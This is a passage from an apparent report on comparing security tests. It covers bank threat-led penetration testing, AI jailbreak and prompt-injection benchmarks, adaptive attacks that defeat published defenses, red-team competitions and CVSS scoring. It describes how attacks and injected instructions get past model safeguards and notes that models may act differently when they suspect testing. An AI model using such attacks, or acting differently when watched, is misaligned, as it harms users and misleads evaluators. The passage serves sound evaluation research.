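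Within four weeks of the end of the attack, the testers report the paths and techniques they tried, including the ones that failed. The defenders then write their own report, listing the steps they detected, with the supporting log entries. Within ten weeks of the attack, the two teams replay it together. They also work through jointly chosen topics, including, where relevant, anything the testers had no chance to try.

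The defenders' report gives the firm a second record of the attack, which makes the testers' account easier to check. If the testers reported copying a file and the defenders' logs have no record of it, the firm can investigate whether its monitoring missed the copying or the testers were mistaken. The replay isn't an independent repetition, because the same testers take part and everyone already knows what they did.

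A threat-led test can take about 60 weeks, not counting time for approvals. A firm has up to six months from notification to submit its scope, and gathering threat intelligence typically takes about four weeks. The attack then takes 12 weeks, the defenders' report and the replay take ten, and eight weeks are allowed for the repair plan.

### What an attestation confirms

At the end, the authority issues an attestation, which also serves as the firm's proof that the test took place, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025). Under the European Commission's regulation, it must give:

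- the dates of the test and the number of days of active attack
- the firm's critical functions in scope, and any that the testers did not test
- whether the firm used its own staff as testers
- the documents that the authority examined

The attestation doesn't have to mention which flags the testers captured or what weaknesses they found, so two banks could receive nearly identical attestations even if the testers took control of one bank's payment system and made no progress at the other.

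An attestation still has value because the authority can refuse to issue one. The ECB's guide gives a breach of secrecy as an example of grounds for refusal, since defenders who know about the test may behave differently. The bank can continue the test for its own benefit, but the test won't count toward the legal requirement.

A bank that operates in several countries benefits most, because it doesn't have to undergo a separate attack in each one. The authority in its home country normally leads the test, while authorities in the other countries can observe or assign their own test managers. The lead authority sends the observers the scope, a summary of the results, the repair plan and the attestation, so they can accept that test instead of requiring their own.

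### Why the results do not rank firms

The Bank of England's guide states that CBEST "is not a pass/fail test", and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) likewise says its tests offer insight into strengths and weaknesses rather than a verdict.

The ECB's *Adopting TIBER-EU will help fulfil DORA requirements* (2024) explains that authorities can recognize each other's tests because the framework's core requirements "ensure that test results are comparable" across countries. To recognize a foreign test, an authority needs to know that it met the same requirements as its own tests, but not whether the foreign bank is safer than a domestic one. The word "comparable" is therefore too strong, because the core requirements set a common procedure and don't show which bank is safer.

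A ranking would be difficult. For example, testers imitating a criminal gang at Bank A spend seven weeks getting into the network and another two reaching the payment system. At Bank B, testers imitating a hostile state are still outside the network after five weeks, so the control team gives them an employee's account. They reach the payment system two weeks later.

The testers reached their target at both banks, receiving help only at Bank B. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that Bank B has the better outer defense. Bank A's testers also failed to get in during their first five weeks, and Bank B's might have got in by the seventh week without help. Once inside, both teams took two weeks to reach the target, but they were imitating different attackers and may have used different methods. A table that recorded only "achieved" for both banks would omit all of this, and one that recorded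 "achieved without help" only for Bank A might exaggerate the difference between the banks.

These differences are deliberate. According to the Bank of England's *2021 CBEST thematic findings*, a letter that regulators sent to firms, the attacks are tailored to each organization's threats and vulnerabilities. A payments company and an insurer have different things to lose, so giving both the same test would be less useful.

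A firm's results are also difficult to compare from one test to the next. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) strongly encourages firms to hire a different provider for each CBEST test, so that they benefit from a wider range of methods and don't rely on one provider. Regulators will ask firms that don't switch to explain why. Switching is sensible for discovering weaknesses, given how little overlap Lin and colleagues found between ten testers on one network. But if a new team finds half as many weaknesses as the last one did, the firm can't tell whether its security has improved or the new team looked elsewhere.

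Outsiders can't redo the comparison from the reports either. Before sharing a CBEST report with the regulators, firms remove server names, command lines and other technical details that would help a real attacker. The regulators can still understand what went wrong and supervise the repairs, but they can't use the report to have someone else repeat the attack.

### What the regulators standardized

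Financial regulators have standardized the roles, phases, minimum criteria and reports for threat-led tests. CBEST's criteria require tests to use current threat intelligence from an accredited provider, run on live systems, and cover the selected services from end to end, except where testers receive agreed help. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* page offers templates and guidance for the stages from initiation to the remediation plan.

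The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* is a good example of a standard report. STAR-FS is a complementary scheme that UK regulators introduced in 2024 to extend threat-led testing to more firms. For each scenario, the testers state whether they achieved the objective fully, partly or not at all, and what help they received. If they fell short, they also explain which defenses would have had to fail for them to succeed.

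The template's sample entries show why the column for help matters. In one, the testers achieve their objective without help. In another, they receive access to the internal network and information about its design, but the security team promptly detects everything they do. The column makes it clear that the second firm resisted an attacker with a considerable head start. An AI red team gets a similar head start when it switches off a product's filters to reach the model behind them, so its report should also record that help.

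The testers also list the techniques they planned and mark each as a success, a failure or "not tried". This keeps readers from mistaking an attack nobody attempted for one the firm's defenses stopped. In the sample text, fictional testers gain enough control to spread destructive software but don't do so. They report the access as achieved and the destruction as something an attacker could have done next.

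Although there is no pass mark, the template has testers give an overall judgment. In its sample summary for senior managers, they fill in whether the firm's security is above, within or below the level they "would expect for this type of organisation". The specification doesn't define that level, so two providers with different experience of the industry could describe equally secure firms differently. A board that read "above" might also take it for a measured result.

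The template also links findings to two public catalogs. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists what a secure organization should do. ATT&CK, maintained by the nonprofit MITRE, lists the methods real attackers use, grouped by purpose into "tactics" such as gaining initial access or stealing passwords. These catalogs let regulators combine reports from different providers. If one provider writes "flat network" and another writes "poor segmentation", a shared code shows that both mean a network an intruder can easily move through.

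A shared catalog only works if testers choose codes consistently, and the template isn't a reliable example. It codes a sample finding of poor detection as PR.AT-1, but the regulators' 2025 thematic report uses the equivalent code for staff awareness and puts weak detection under DE.CM. The template also uses codes from an older version of the NIST framework, while the regulators now use version 2.0. Anyone counting findings by code would need to check how the testers assigned the codes and convert the older ones. AI testers who adopt a common list of failures will face the same problem, and could measure it by having several teams code the same findings.

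### What the tests have found

The UK regulators publish anonymized findings so that firms outside the latest round can learn from them. The 2021 letter drew on more than 400 findings from 20 firms, an average of more than 20 per firm. The 2025 report covers 13 assessments, and the regulators counted 469 successful tactics in them, or about 36 per assessment.

These averages don't show that firms became easier to attack. A finding is a weakness or another observation about the firm, while a successful tactic is part of an attack. One weakness can make several tactics possible. The regulators don't explain exactly how they counted tactics. ATT&CK has only about 14, so an average of 36 presumably includes repeated uses of the same tactic or counts individual techniques. The regulators also don't give the number of failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the 469 successful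 tactics.

The reports are more informative about the kinds of weakness. The table shows common examples from the Bank of England's 2023, 2024 and 2025 reports.

| Area | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and passwords | Poorly protected administrator accounts; no second login check on critical systems | Weak passwords; excessive access rights; no second login check | Weak passwords; excessive access rights |
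| Configuration | Insecure or untested settings | Inconsistent settings; missing security updates | Inconsistent settings; missing security updates |
| Networks | Too little separation between parts of the network | "Flat" networks; development and live systems not separated | Too little separation, including between development and live systems |
| Detection | Missing activity logs, or logs not kept long enough | Poorly tuned monitoring; stolen data leaving unnoticed | Poorly tuned monitoring; stolen data leaving unnoticed |
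| Staff | Passwords in accessible internal files; sensitive details in job advertisements | Passwords in shared files; staff deceived by phishing | Passwords in spreadsheets and shared files; phishing; helpdesks that did not check callers' identities |

Most of these are basic failures. For example, an intruder can open a shared spreadsheet of passwords without any new technique. The regulators called network weaknesses a recurring issue in 2023, and in 2024 they again stressed gaps in firms' "foundational cyber defences".

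The 2023 report also describes successes. Staff at some firms quickly reported simulated phishing emails, some passwords withstood cracking, and some security teams removed the intruders before they could affect important services. The regulators found that firms with more mature security were more likely to disrupt the most sophisticated or persistent attackers. They give no figures, but the finding is some evidence that the tests can distinguish strong defenses from weak ones, even though the regulators don't use them to rank firms.

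### Threat-intelligence scores

Unlike the attacks, CBEST's assessment of firms' own threat-intelligence work produces scores, which measure how well a firm collects and uses information about attackers. In 2025, the self-assessed scores exceeded their targets in all four areas. Most firms rated their day-to-day intelligence operations highest, whereas operations had been among the lowest-scoring areas in 2023 and 2024.

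The change may mean that firms improved, but different firms may have taken part. The measuring tool may also have changed, since the fourth area was called "resilience" in 2023 and "functional management" in 2025.

Under the Bank of England's guide, firms first score themselves and must provide evidence for each score. The threat-intelligence provider then reviews and challenges the scores before the two agree on them. The provider bases its challenges on its experience of similar firms, so some providers may be stricter than others.

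Even accurate scores would not show that a firm can resist an attack. A bank may know a lot about a criminal gang and still leave passwords in a shared folder. The 2025 results are consistent with this. Firms beat their intelligence targets, but testers in the same round still exploited poorly tuned monitoring and exposed passwords. Likewise, an AI developer's score for its safety procedures could not replace the results of attacks on its model.

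### Why the same weaknesses keep appearing

One explanation is that firms fix the fault the testers found but not its cause. A bank might delete a spreadsheet of passwords but give its staff no convenient, safe place to keep them, so another appears the next year. In the 2025 report, the regulators warn that quick fixes often leave the underlying weaknesses in place, which lends this explanation some support. But they don't report how many firms had the same weakness in two successive tests, so the size of the problem is unknown.

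Attackers may also have improved, and so may the testers who imitate them. This could account for some of the failures in detection, because monitoring tuned to last year's tools may miss this year's. The NCSC adds in the 2025 report that AI has made phishing easier. But better attackers are a poor explanation for flat networks and unprotected passwords, which were weaknesses long before attackers used AI.

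The same weaknesses may also recur because the regulators are testing different firms. They choose participants according to their supervisory priorities, and sometimes order a test after an incident, so the firms in one year's report aren't a random sample of the sector. If most of the 13 assessments in 2025 were of firms new to CBEST, we could learn little from the repeated weaknesses about whether a test helps the firm that undergoes it. They would be a more worrying sign that lessons aren't spreading across the sector, because those firms could have read the earlier reports.

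The same pattern could appear even if security were improving, because the regulators list common weaknesses under broad headings without saying how many firms had each one. If the share of firms with poorly separated networks had fallen from 90% to 40%, network separation would probably still be on the list. Leg-ups and insider scenarios also take testers past a firm's outer defenses, so internal weaknesses can appear in almost every test.

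The last two explanations are enough to account for the pattern, so the repeated weaknesses are only weak evidence that the tests don't work, and no evidence that they do. Regulators could largely settle the question by publishing, for each weakness, how many firms had it and how many of those also had it in their previous test. These counts wouldn't identify any firm or require identical attacks, though a change of testers would still affect them somewhat.

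### National differences and the supply of testers

Rules varied between countries even under a shared European framework. *The Big TIBER Encyclopedia*, by NVISO, a security company that sells these tests, compares the rules of 16 countries as of July 2024, before DORA applied. Five countries required testers and defenders to work together after the attack, nine made this optional and two didn't mention it. The EU regulation has since made this joint work compulsory for the tests it covers.

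Ten of the countries also used a generic threat landscape report by default. This report summarizes the criminal and political threats to a country's financial sector, and the provider that writes a firm's scenarios can start from it. The EU regulation still leaves such reports optional, so similar banks in two countries may face scenarios that started from different material. NVISO considered the national differences minor overall, but in its own tests the closing phase lasted from two weeks to more than six months.

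The supply of testers may be a bigger constraint. *Comparing the TIBER EU Framework with Other Established Non EU TLPT Frameworks* (2026), from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, quotes feedback that the requirements for testers and threat-intelligence providers are too strict for a market with so few of them. It also cites a Bank of Italy paper that found a shortage of skilled people and a concentrated market in Italy. A firm will find it harder to change providers between tests where only a few companies qualify.

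Neither the Bank of England's guide nor the EU regulation gives the cost of a test. The firm hires and pays both providers. Under the regulation, firms in the same group that share systems should preferably be tested jointly if that would save money without weakening the testing.

### Whether tested firms became safer

The ECB wrote in 2024 that more than 100 TIBER-EU tests had taken place without a noteworthy incident and had helped to improve firms' resilience. The lack of incidents matters because the tests attack live banking systems and could easily have caused serious disruption. The claim about resilience is harder to assess because the ECB created the framework and gives no measurements from before and after the tests. Neither its paper nor the UK reports of 2023 to 2025 cites an independent evaluation.

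Such an evaluation would be difficult. Comparing break-ins at tested and untested firms would be misleading, because regulators select the most important firms for testing, and those firms probably attract more capable attackers. A better design would follow the same firms through successive tests and keep at least one scenario and its leg-ups unchanged.

For now, the evidence supports trusting how a test was run, which is enough for authorities to accept each other's tests. It also gives untested firms a list of common weaknesses to look for, but it doesn't show which of two banks is harder to break into.

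## Fixing the attacks, the attacker's budget and the AI system under test

Threat-led tests imitate different attackers at different banks, which is one reason their results can't be used to rank the banks. AI testers can send the same attacks to every model, or they can give attackers a goal and let them adapt their methods to the model's responses. There are good arguments for both designs, but they can produce very different success rates for the same system.

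### The same attacks for every model

When the attacks are fixed, a difference between two models' results has few possible explanations. If both models receive the same 1,000 prompts under the same conditions, the attackers' skill and luck can't explain why one failed more often. A second laboratory can run the same prompts, and a developer can rerun them on every new version of a model.

Research on software that detects network intruders shows what can happen without a shared test. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, found three careful comparisons of detection algorithms that each ranked a different kind of algorithm first. In one, the winner was 99.9% accurate and its rivals were 98% accurate. Le argues that differences in test design explain the conflicting results better than differences between the algorithms do.

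MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared AI benchmarks, published a draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, in October 2025. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe the procedure for text models:

1. The testers send the model 1,200 undisguised prompts that cover 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm.
2. An evaluator, which is a language model with detailed instructions, labels each response as violating or non-violating. The share of non-violating responses is the baseline score.
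3. A program rewrites every prompt using every attack tactic in the benchmark, such as role-play or misdirection, and the testers send the new prompts to the same model.
4. The same evaluator labels the new responses. It also sees the original prompt, so it knows what the attacker was really asking for.
5. The testers subtract the score under attack from the baseline score. The difference is the "resilience gap".

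Across 39 text models, the average score fell from 79.9% to 60.1%. The benchmark has five grades, and 35 of the 39 models dropped by at least one. A smaller trial covered five models that accept images as well as text. It used 400 prompts and only two tactics, and the average score fell from 83.3% to 58.0%.

The gap measures how much the attacks change a model's behavior, but a small gap doesn't mean a model is safe. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 text categories, at 6.4 points, and also the lowest score under attack, at 52.9%. The models already failed so often without an attack that the attacks caused fewer additional failures. A buyer should look first at the score under attack.

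The same evaluator may be less accurate in one round than in the other. When Goel and colleagues checked the evaluator on attack prompts, it wrongly flagged 29.7% of the harmless responses. Its false-positive rate can't have been that high in the baseline round, where it flagged only 20.1% of all responses. Part of the resilience gap may therefore come from the evaluator making more mistakes on attack prompts.

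MLCommons has since acknowledged this kind of problem. It released version 0.7 in February 2026 without any model results and announced, "This is not a Benchmark release" (MLCommons, 2026). In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain that an evaluator's overall accuracy can hide blind spots for particular kinds of attack. They thought publishing comparisons before measuring those blind spots could mislead readers.

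Version 0.7 instead sorts attacks by how they manipulate the model, and its rules put each prompt in exactly one category. Without such rules, two organizations could both report on "role-play attacks" after testing quite different prompts. The scheme covers only attacks that fit in a single message, not those that use long conversations or instructions hidden in web pages or documents. MLCommons had planned a full version 1.0 for early 2026, but in June its website still listed version 0.5 as the draft release.

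Any fixed test is limited by its choice of tactics. In the image trial, one tactic produced violating responses every time on one model and never on another. Omitting that tactic from a benchmark could considerably change how the two models compare. MLCommons also keeps its attacks secret, so outsiders can't rerun the test, as with Gray Swan's private test items. It published the version 0.5 results without naming the models, all of which had downloadable weights, so outsiders can't use the results to choose a model.

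### A fixed test of named models

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, names the models it tests. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. A program combined the blocks at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500. The researchers tested these on 360 requests for help with attacks in five domains (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber). To save money, they dropped weak jailbreaks early and ran only the rest on all 360 requests. They counted a jailbreak as "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

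| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 specified by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Both attack sets ranked the models in the same order, but the size of the difference depended on the set. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini in the random set and 1.7 times as many in the expert's set. The two sets also ranked the domains similarly by weakness in those two models, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Randomly assembled attacks can apparently find a model's weak areas, though the exact counts reflect the attack set more than the model.

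The test couldn't separate the two strongest models. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adjust to the target's responses because these cost much more to run, although they note that these can be particularly effective against robust models. They therefore treat the test as a minimum standard. A model that fails lacks defenses its competitors already use, but one that passes may still be insecure. Other fixed tests should probably be read the same way.

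### A scripted test in computer security

MITRE has tested security companies' products in its ATT&CK Evaluations since 2019. In each round, it imitates known hacking groups and runs the same scripted attack against many vendors' detection products. In 2025, it imitated Scattered Spider and the Chinese state-backed group Mustang Panda, according to SC Media. MITRE (2025) publishes the results but does not rank the vendors.

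Vendors did the ranking themselves. Microsoft used its position in its marketing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), and Palo Alto Networks advertised 100% detection of the attackers' techniques in two successive rounds. Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester quoted in SecurityWeek, advised readers not to trust such claims. She thought a vendor claiming 100% was probably doing at least one of three things: showing only favorable results, using settings that would be unrealistic on a real network, or treating the evaluation as a contest.

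Unrealistic settings would be as much of a problem for AI. A developer could pass a fixed jailbreak test with a filter too strict for customers to accept. Testers can guard against this by sending ordinary requests to the same configuration and reporting how many it refuses.

Techzine counted 30 vendors in the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft announced its withdrawal from the 2025 round in June, and Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne followed in September. All three said they wanted to concentrate on other work, which in Microsoft's case was its security program and product development (Selvaraj, 2025, *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*). SentinelOne (2025) still praised the evaluations for having set the standard. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* suggests that market conditions also played a part.

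None of these explanations involves a fault in the fixed script, so the withdrawals are not evidence that scripted tests measure badly. But they show that a voluntary comparison can lose its value to buyers, who in 2025 could no longer compare three of the largest vendors with the rest. A company that has already advertised two perfect scores also has little to gain from a third round.

### Attackers who adapt

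The main argument for letting attackers adapt is that when a known attack fails, real attackers study the defense and look for a way around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, using either fixed lists of attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defense.

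Nasr and colleagues used automated, adaptive attackers that proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. For each defense, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work. Against two defenses that add cues to the prompt to keep the model on the user's task, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks beat three of four separate detection filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

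This is probably because developers had built many of these defenses around known attacks. A defense can learn to recognize the examples in a public list without learning what they have in common. Nasr and colleagues observe that a defense which stops almost every attack in a public benchmark often gives way more easily than most when someone tries a new one.

They also ran an online competition with more than 500 people. On a selected group of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted as broken by the humans if any participant broke it, so the result shows that people could succeed where the software had failed, but not that a typical participant was better than the software.

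This is strong evidence that a low success rate on a fixed list doesn't establish security. Nasr and colleagues warn that it is much less useful for ranking defenses, because they attacked different defenses with different methods on different benchmarks. The filter with the 71% rate may be more robust than the other three, or the attack used on it may have been less suitable. The researchers also gave their attackers ample computing power, because they were testing whether each defense could be broken at all, not how hard it was to break.

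That assumption is standard in security research and right for testing a claim that a defense is secure. But if a determined attacker can break both products a buyer is comparing, the buyer needs to know which one holds out longer against the same effort, so the testers have to limit that effort.

Letting an attacker continue the conversation can also raise or lower the success rate. Cisco (2026) compared success rates for single messages with those for conversations of several turns. The rates differed by 55 points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite. Differences that large can easily change how two models rank.

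### Large public competitions

In a competition, many people attack many models under one set of rules but choose their own methods. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, including one where the agent was an assistant with access to patients' medical records. The participants didn't know which model they were attacking. An automated judge gave the first verdict, and experts from the institute could review appeals.

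The participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The results can be stated in at least three ways:

- about 3.4% of all attempts succeeded
- the average success rate was 12.7% on the organizers' main measure, which divides successes by user sessions
- every model eventually failed on every behavior that the participants targeted

All three describe the same event, so two competitions can be compared only if both state what they are counting.

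The models didn't all face the same test either, even under common rules. The organizers added OpenAI's o3 late and caution that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. By then the participants had presumably learned what worked on the other models. The competition also rewarded speed, first breaks and the total number of breaks, so participants had reason to concentrate on whatever looked easiest.

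The organizers then built a fixed test from the competition's attacks. They selected up to five strong attacks for each combination of model and behavior, 4,700 in all, and ran them on 19 models. The models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviors with one attempt per behavior, and most failed on nearly all of them with ten attempts. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

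Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were also more likely to work on others. A shared test built only from attacks on weak models may therefore be too easy to reveal differences between strong ones. But attacks generally worked best on the model that people had written them for, so a fair test needs attacks written for every model under comparison, or for none of them.

When more attackers take part in a competition, someone is more likely to find a rare weakness, but the raw success rate is harder to compare with that of a smaller competition.

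### What to fix about the target

Even identical attacks give different results if the two laboratories test different versions or configurations of a system. The test record should cover at least seven things:

- *Model version.* The name on the screen may not identify the model that answered. XOOMAR, in *95% of Claude Fable 5 Sessions Put AI Safety on Trial*, reports that Anthropic's safeguards pass some sensitive requests from Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that another model had produced some of the outputs, according to SecurityWeek.
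- *System prompt.* These are the standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the user's first message. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the programming interface (API) without a system prompt.
- *Filters.* A filter can block an attack that the model itself would have obeyed, and a developer can change the filter without changing the model's name.
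- *Tools.* In the 2025 competition, attacks hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. An agent that reads email or web pages is open to the first kind.
- *Sampling and reasoning settings.* Randomness affects how much an attacker gains from repeated tries. The effect of longer reasoning is less clear. Timm and colleagues expect it to make models harder to jailbreak, but in the competition it helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly and made almost no difference to o3-mini.
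- *Level of access.* An attacker who knows more can do more. One defense that Nasr and colleagues tested gave way 76% of the time to an attacker who didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time to one who did. Their attacks on filters also used the filters' confidence scores, which many real attackers would never see.
- *Account type.* Some customers get a different model or different safeguards. XOOMAR reports that Anthropic gave selected security partners access to Claude Mythos 5, and Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a phased release based on trust. A test from an ordinary account may not apply to a vetted one.

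Matching all seven may still not be enough, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) advises reading its alignment results alongside findings on this awareness.

Two AI systems can be compared without identical settings. A buyer choosing between finished products wants to test each one with its normal filters and system prompt. A researcher comparing the underlying models would turn those off, if the developers allow it. Either comparison can be fair, but results from one can't be compared with results from the other.

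Sometimes testers can show that a mismatch in settings doesn't matter. Timm and colleagues first screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level, and Grok and Gemini at a high one. If more reasoning makes models harder to jailbreak, this put Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage, but they were still the hardest to jailbreak.

### Two developers' figures

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows how much the target's configuration and the number of attempts can matter. VentureBeat reported these prompt-injection results:

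| Where Opus 4.6 was working | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Computer screen, with extended thinking | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Computer screen, with extended thinking | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Computer screen, with extended thinking | 200 | On | 57.1% |

Anthropic could have accurately described the same model as unbreakable or as more likely than not to be broken, depending on which row of the results it cited. The safeguards helped on the computer screen, but an attacker who kept trying still got through more than half of the time.

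OpenAI instead reports the share of attempts in its own test environments on which a model fails. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 card put the Sol version's failure rate at about 0.05% for direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, generated these attacks. For instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, the average failure rate was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

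Sol's 3.77% and the 2.0% that The Decoder reports for Anthropic's newer Opus 5 don't show which model is safer, because the tests differed. Anthropic's figure is the chance of a breach within 15 attempts, using attacks collected in a competition and without added safeguards. The extra attempts can only have raised Anthropic's figure, which favors OpenAI in the comparison. Nobody can say which model the difference in attacks favors, because neither developer ran the other's attacks.

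Developers usually compare a new model only with their own earlier ones. OpenAI, for example, describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that such a comparison can show improvement, but not how a model compares with its competitors.

### A fixed core and a free attack with a budget

Organizations could combine the two designs by agreeing on a fixed set of attacks that everyone runs, then adding a period in which attackers choose their own methods, with the same budget for every system. The fixed attacks would catch known weaknesses and show whether two laboratories get the same result on the same system. The open period would show how well a system holds up when someone tries to get around its defenses.

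The core should contain equal numbers of attacks that people developed against each of several companies' models. It will become less useful as developers learn to block the attacks, so the organizers should replace part of it each round and keep the rest to track changes over time. Maple and colleagues recommend releasing benchmark materials under access controls instead of publishing them. Controlled access would let qualified laboratories repeat the test without giving everyone else working attacks.

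For the free part, the same attackers should work on every system, in random order and without being told which one they face. Random order prevents the problem that o3 may have had, when attackers reached it with several weeks of practice behind them. The budget should state:

- how many attempts the attackers may make at each goal
- how many hours people may spend, and how much money or computing power automated attackers may use
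- what the attackers know about the defenses, and whether they see any scores or error messages
- whether they may practice on a copy of the system first

The rules also need to define what counts as an attempt. Nasr and colleagues note that the GCG attack queries its target 512 times at each of its 500 steps, or 256,000 times in total. If testers count only the final prompt, GCG has used one attempt, while a person who typed ten messages has used ten. Counting every query the target answers would treat both alike. If attackers search on a copy of the target instead, testers can report the cost of that search separately. Timm and colleagues already express the attacker's effort in money, estimating that it costs $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

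Testers should then report the result at several points in the budget, so that readers see a curve and not a single rate. Suppose the same attackers pursue 100 goals on each of two email assistants:

| Attempts allowed per goal | Goals reached on assistant A | Goals reached on assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | 21 |
| 100 | 60 | 27 |

Reporting only the first row would favor A, while reporting only the last would favor B. A company that blocks a sender after one suspicious message might reasonably choose A. A company whose assistant reads mail from anyone should prefer B, because attackers can keep trying.

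The free part will be harder to reproduce than the fixed core, since another group of attackers would have different ideas. Running it with two or more groups would show how much the curve depends on who attacks. The curve also stops at the budget of 100 attempts. Assistant A's curve is still rising steeply at that point, so an attacker who kept trying would probably reach many of the remaining 40 goals.

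## Rating how serious a finding is and how much effort it took

Suppose testers attack two chatbots 1,000 times each and succeed ten times with each. The first chatbot tells ten rude jokes, while the second tells nine and gives working instructions for a nerve agent. The success rate is 1% for both, but few buyers would call them equally safe. The rate also doesn't show whether getting those instructions took a beginner ten minutes or an expert a week.

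Computer security has standard ways to rate both seriousness and effort. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how serious a software flaw is. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, rates how much effort an attack takes.

### Scoring one software flaw

A CVSS base score runs from 0 to 10 and puts a flaw in one of four bands: low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) or critical (9.0 and above). In version 3.1, scorers answer eight questions about the flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a score.

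FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, publishes worked examples. One in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1* (2019) is an old flaw in Adobe Acrobat that lets an attacker run code on the computer of anyone who opens a malformed PDF.

| Component | Question | Answer for the Acrobat flaw | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | From where can the attacker exploit the flaw? | Local, because the flaw is in software on the victim's computer | 0.55 |
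| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | Does the attacker need an account? | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | Does someone else have to do something? | Required: the victim opens the file | 0.62 |
| Scope | Does the damage cross into a separately protected system? | Unchanged | selects the formula |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | How badly can the attacker expose data, alter it or stop the system? | High for all three | 0.56 each |

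The impact part of the score is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87, where 0.44 is 1 − 0.56. The exploitability part is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.83. The unrounded parts add up to 7.71, which the formula rounds up to 7.8, in the high band.

The first answer is debatable, since the PDF usually arrives by email or from a website. A scorer who answers "network" gets 8.8. If the scorer also thinks the damage spreads beyond the original system, the score is 9.6, and a company that repairs critical flaws first would prioritize this one.

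The base score also leaves out how many systems have the flaw. Heartbleed, which exposed passwords and private keys on web servers, scores 7.5, slightly less than the Acrobat flaw, because attackers could read data but not change it.

### Whether scorers agree

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four security flaws each. The participants had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average. About 60% rated an Acrobat flaw's attack vector as local and 40% as network. Answers on scope also split about 60 to 40 for every flaw the researchers analyzed, and one participant compared people's answers to "10 coin tosses". Another flaw let an attacker plant a script in a web page, where it would run in any visitor's browser. Only 58% gave the official answer that visiting the page counts as user interaction.

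These splits are probably close to a worst case, because the researchers chose components that experts had called difficult. Years of using CVSS had no measurable effect on accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. Only 11 participants had taken FIRST's course on version 3.1, so the study provides little evidence about whether formal training would help.

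Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same problems again, and 68% of them changed their severity band for at least one. They changed the band in 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%).

Published scores show similar disagreement. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scores software flaws, and so do many of the organizations that register them, such as Microsoft. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared 44,180 flaws that had a score from both. For 73% of the 266 registering organizations, the typical flaw's score differed from the NVD's on at least one component. That share falls to 48% if flaws that the NVD left unscored count as agreement.

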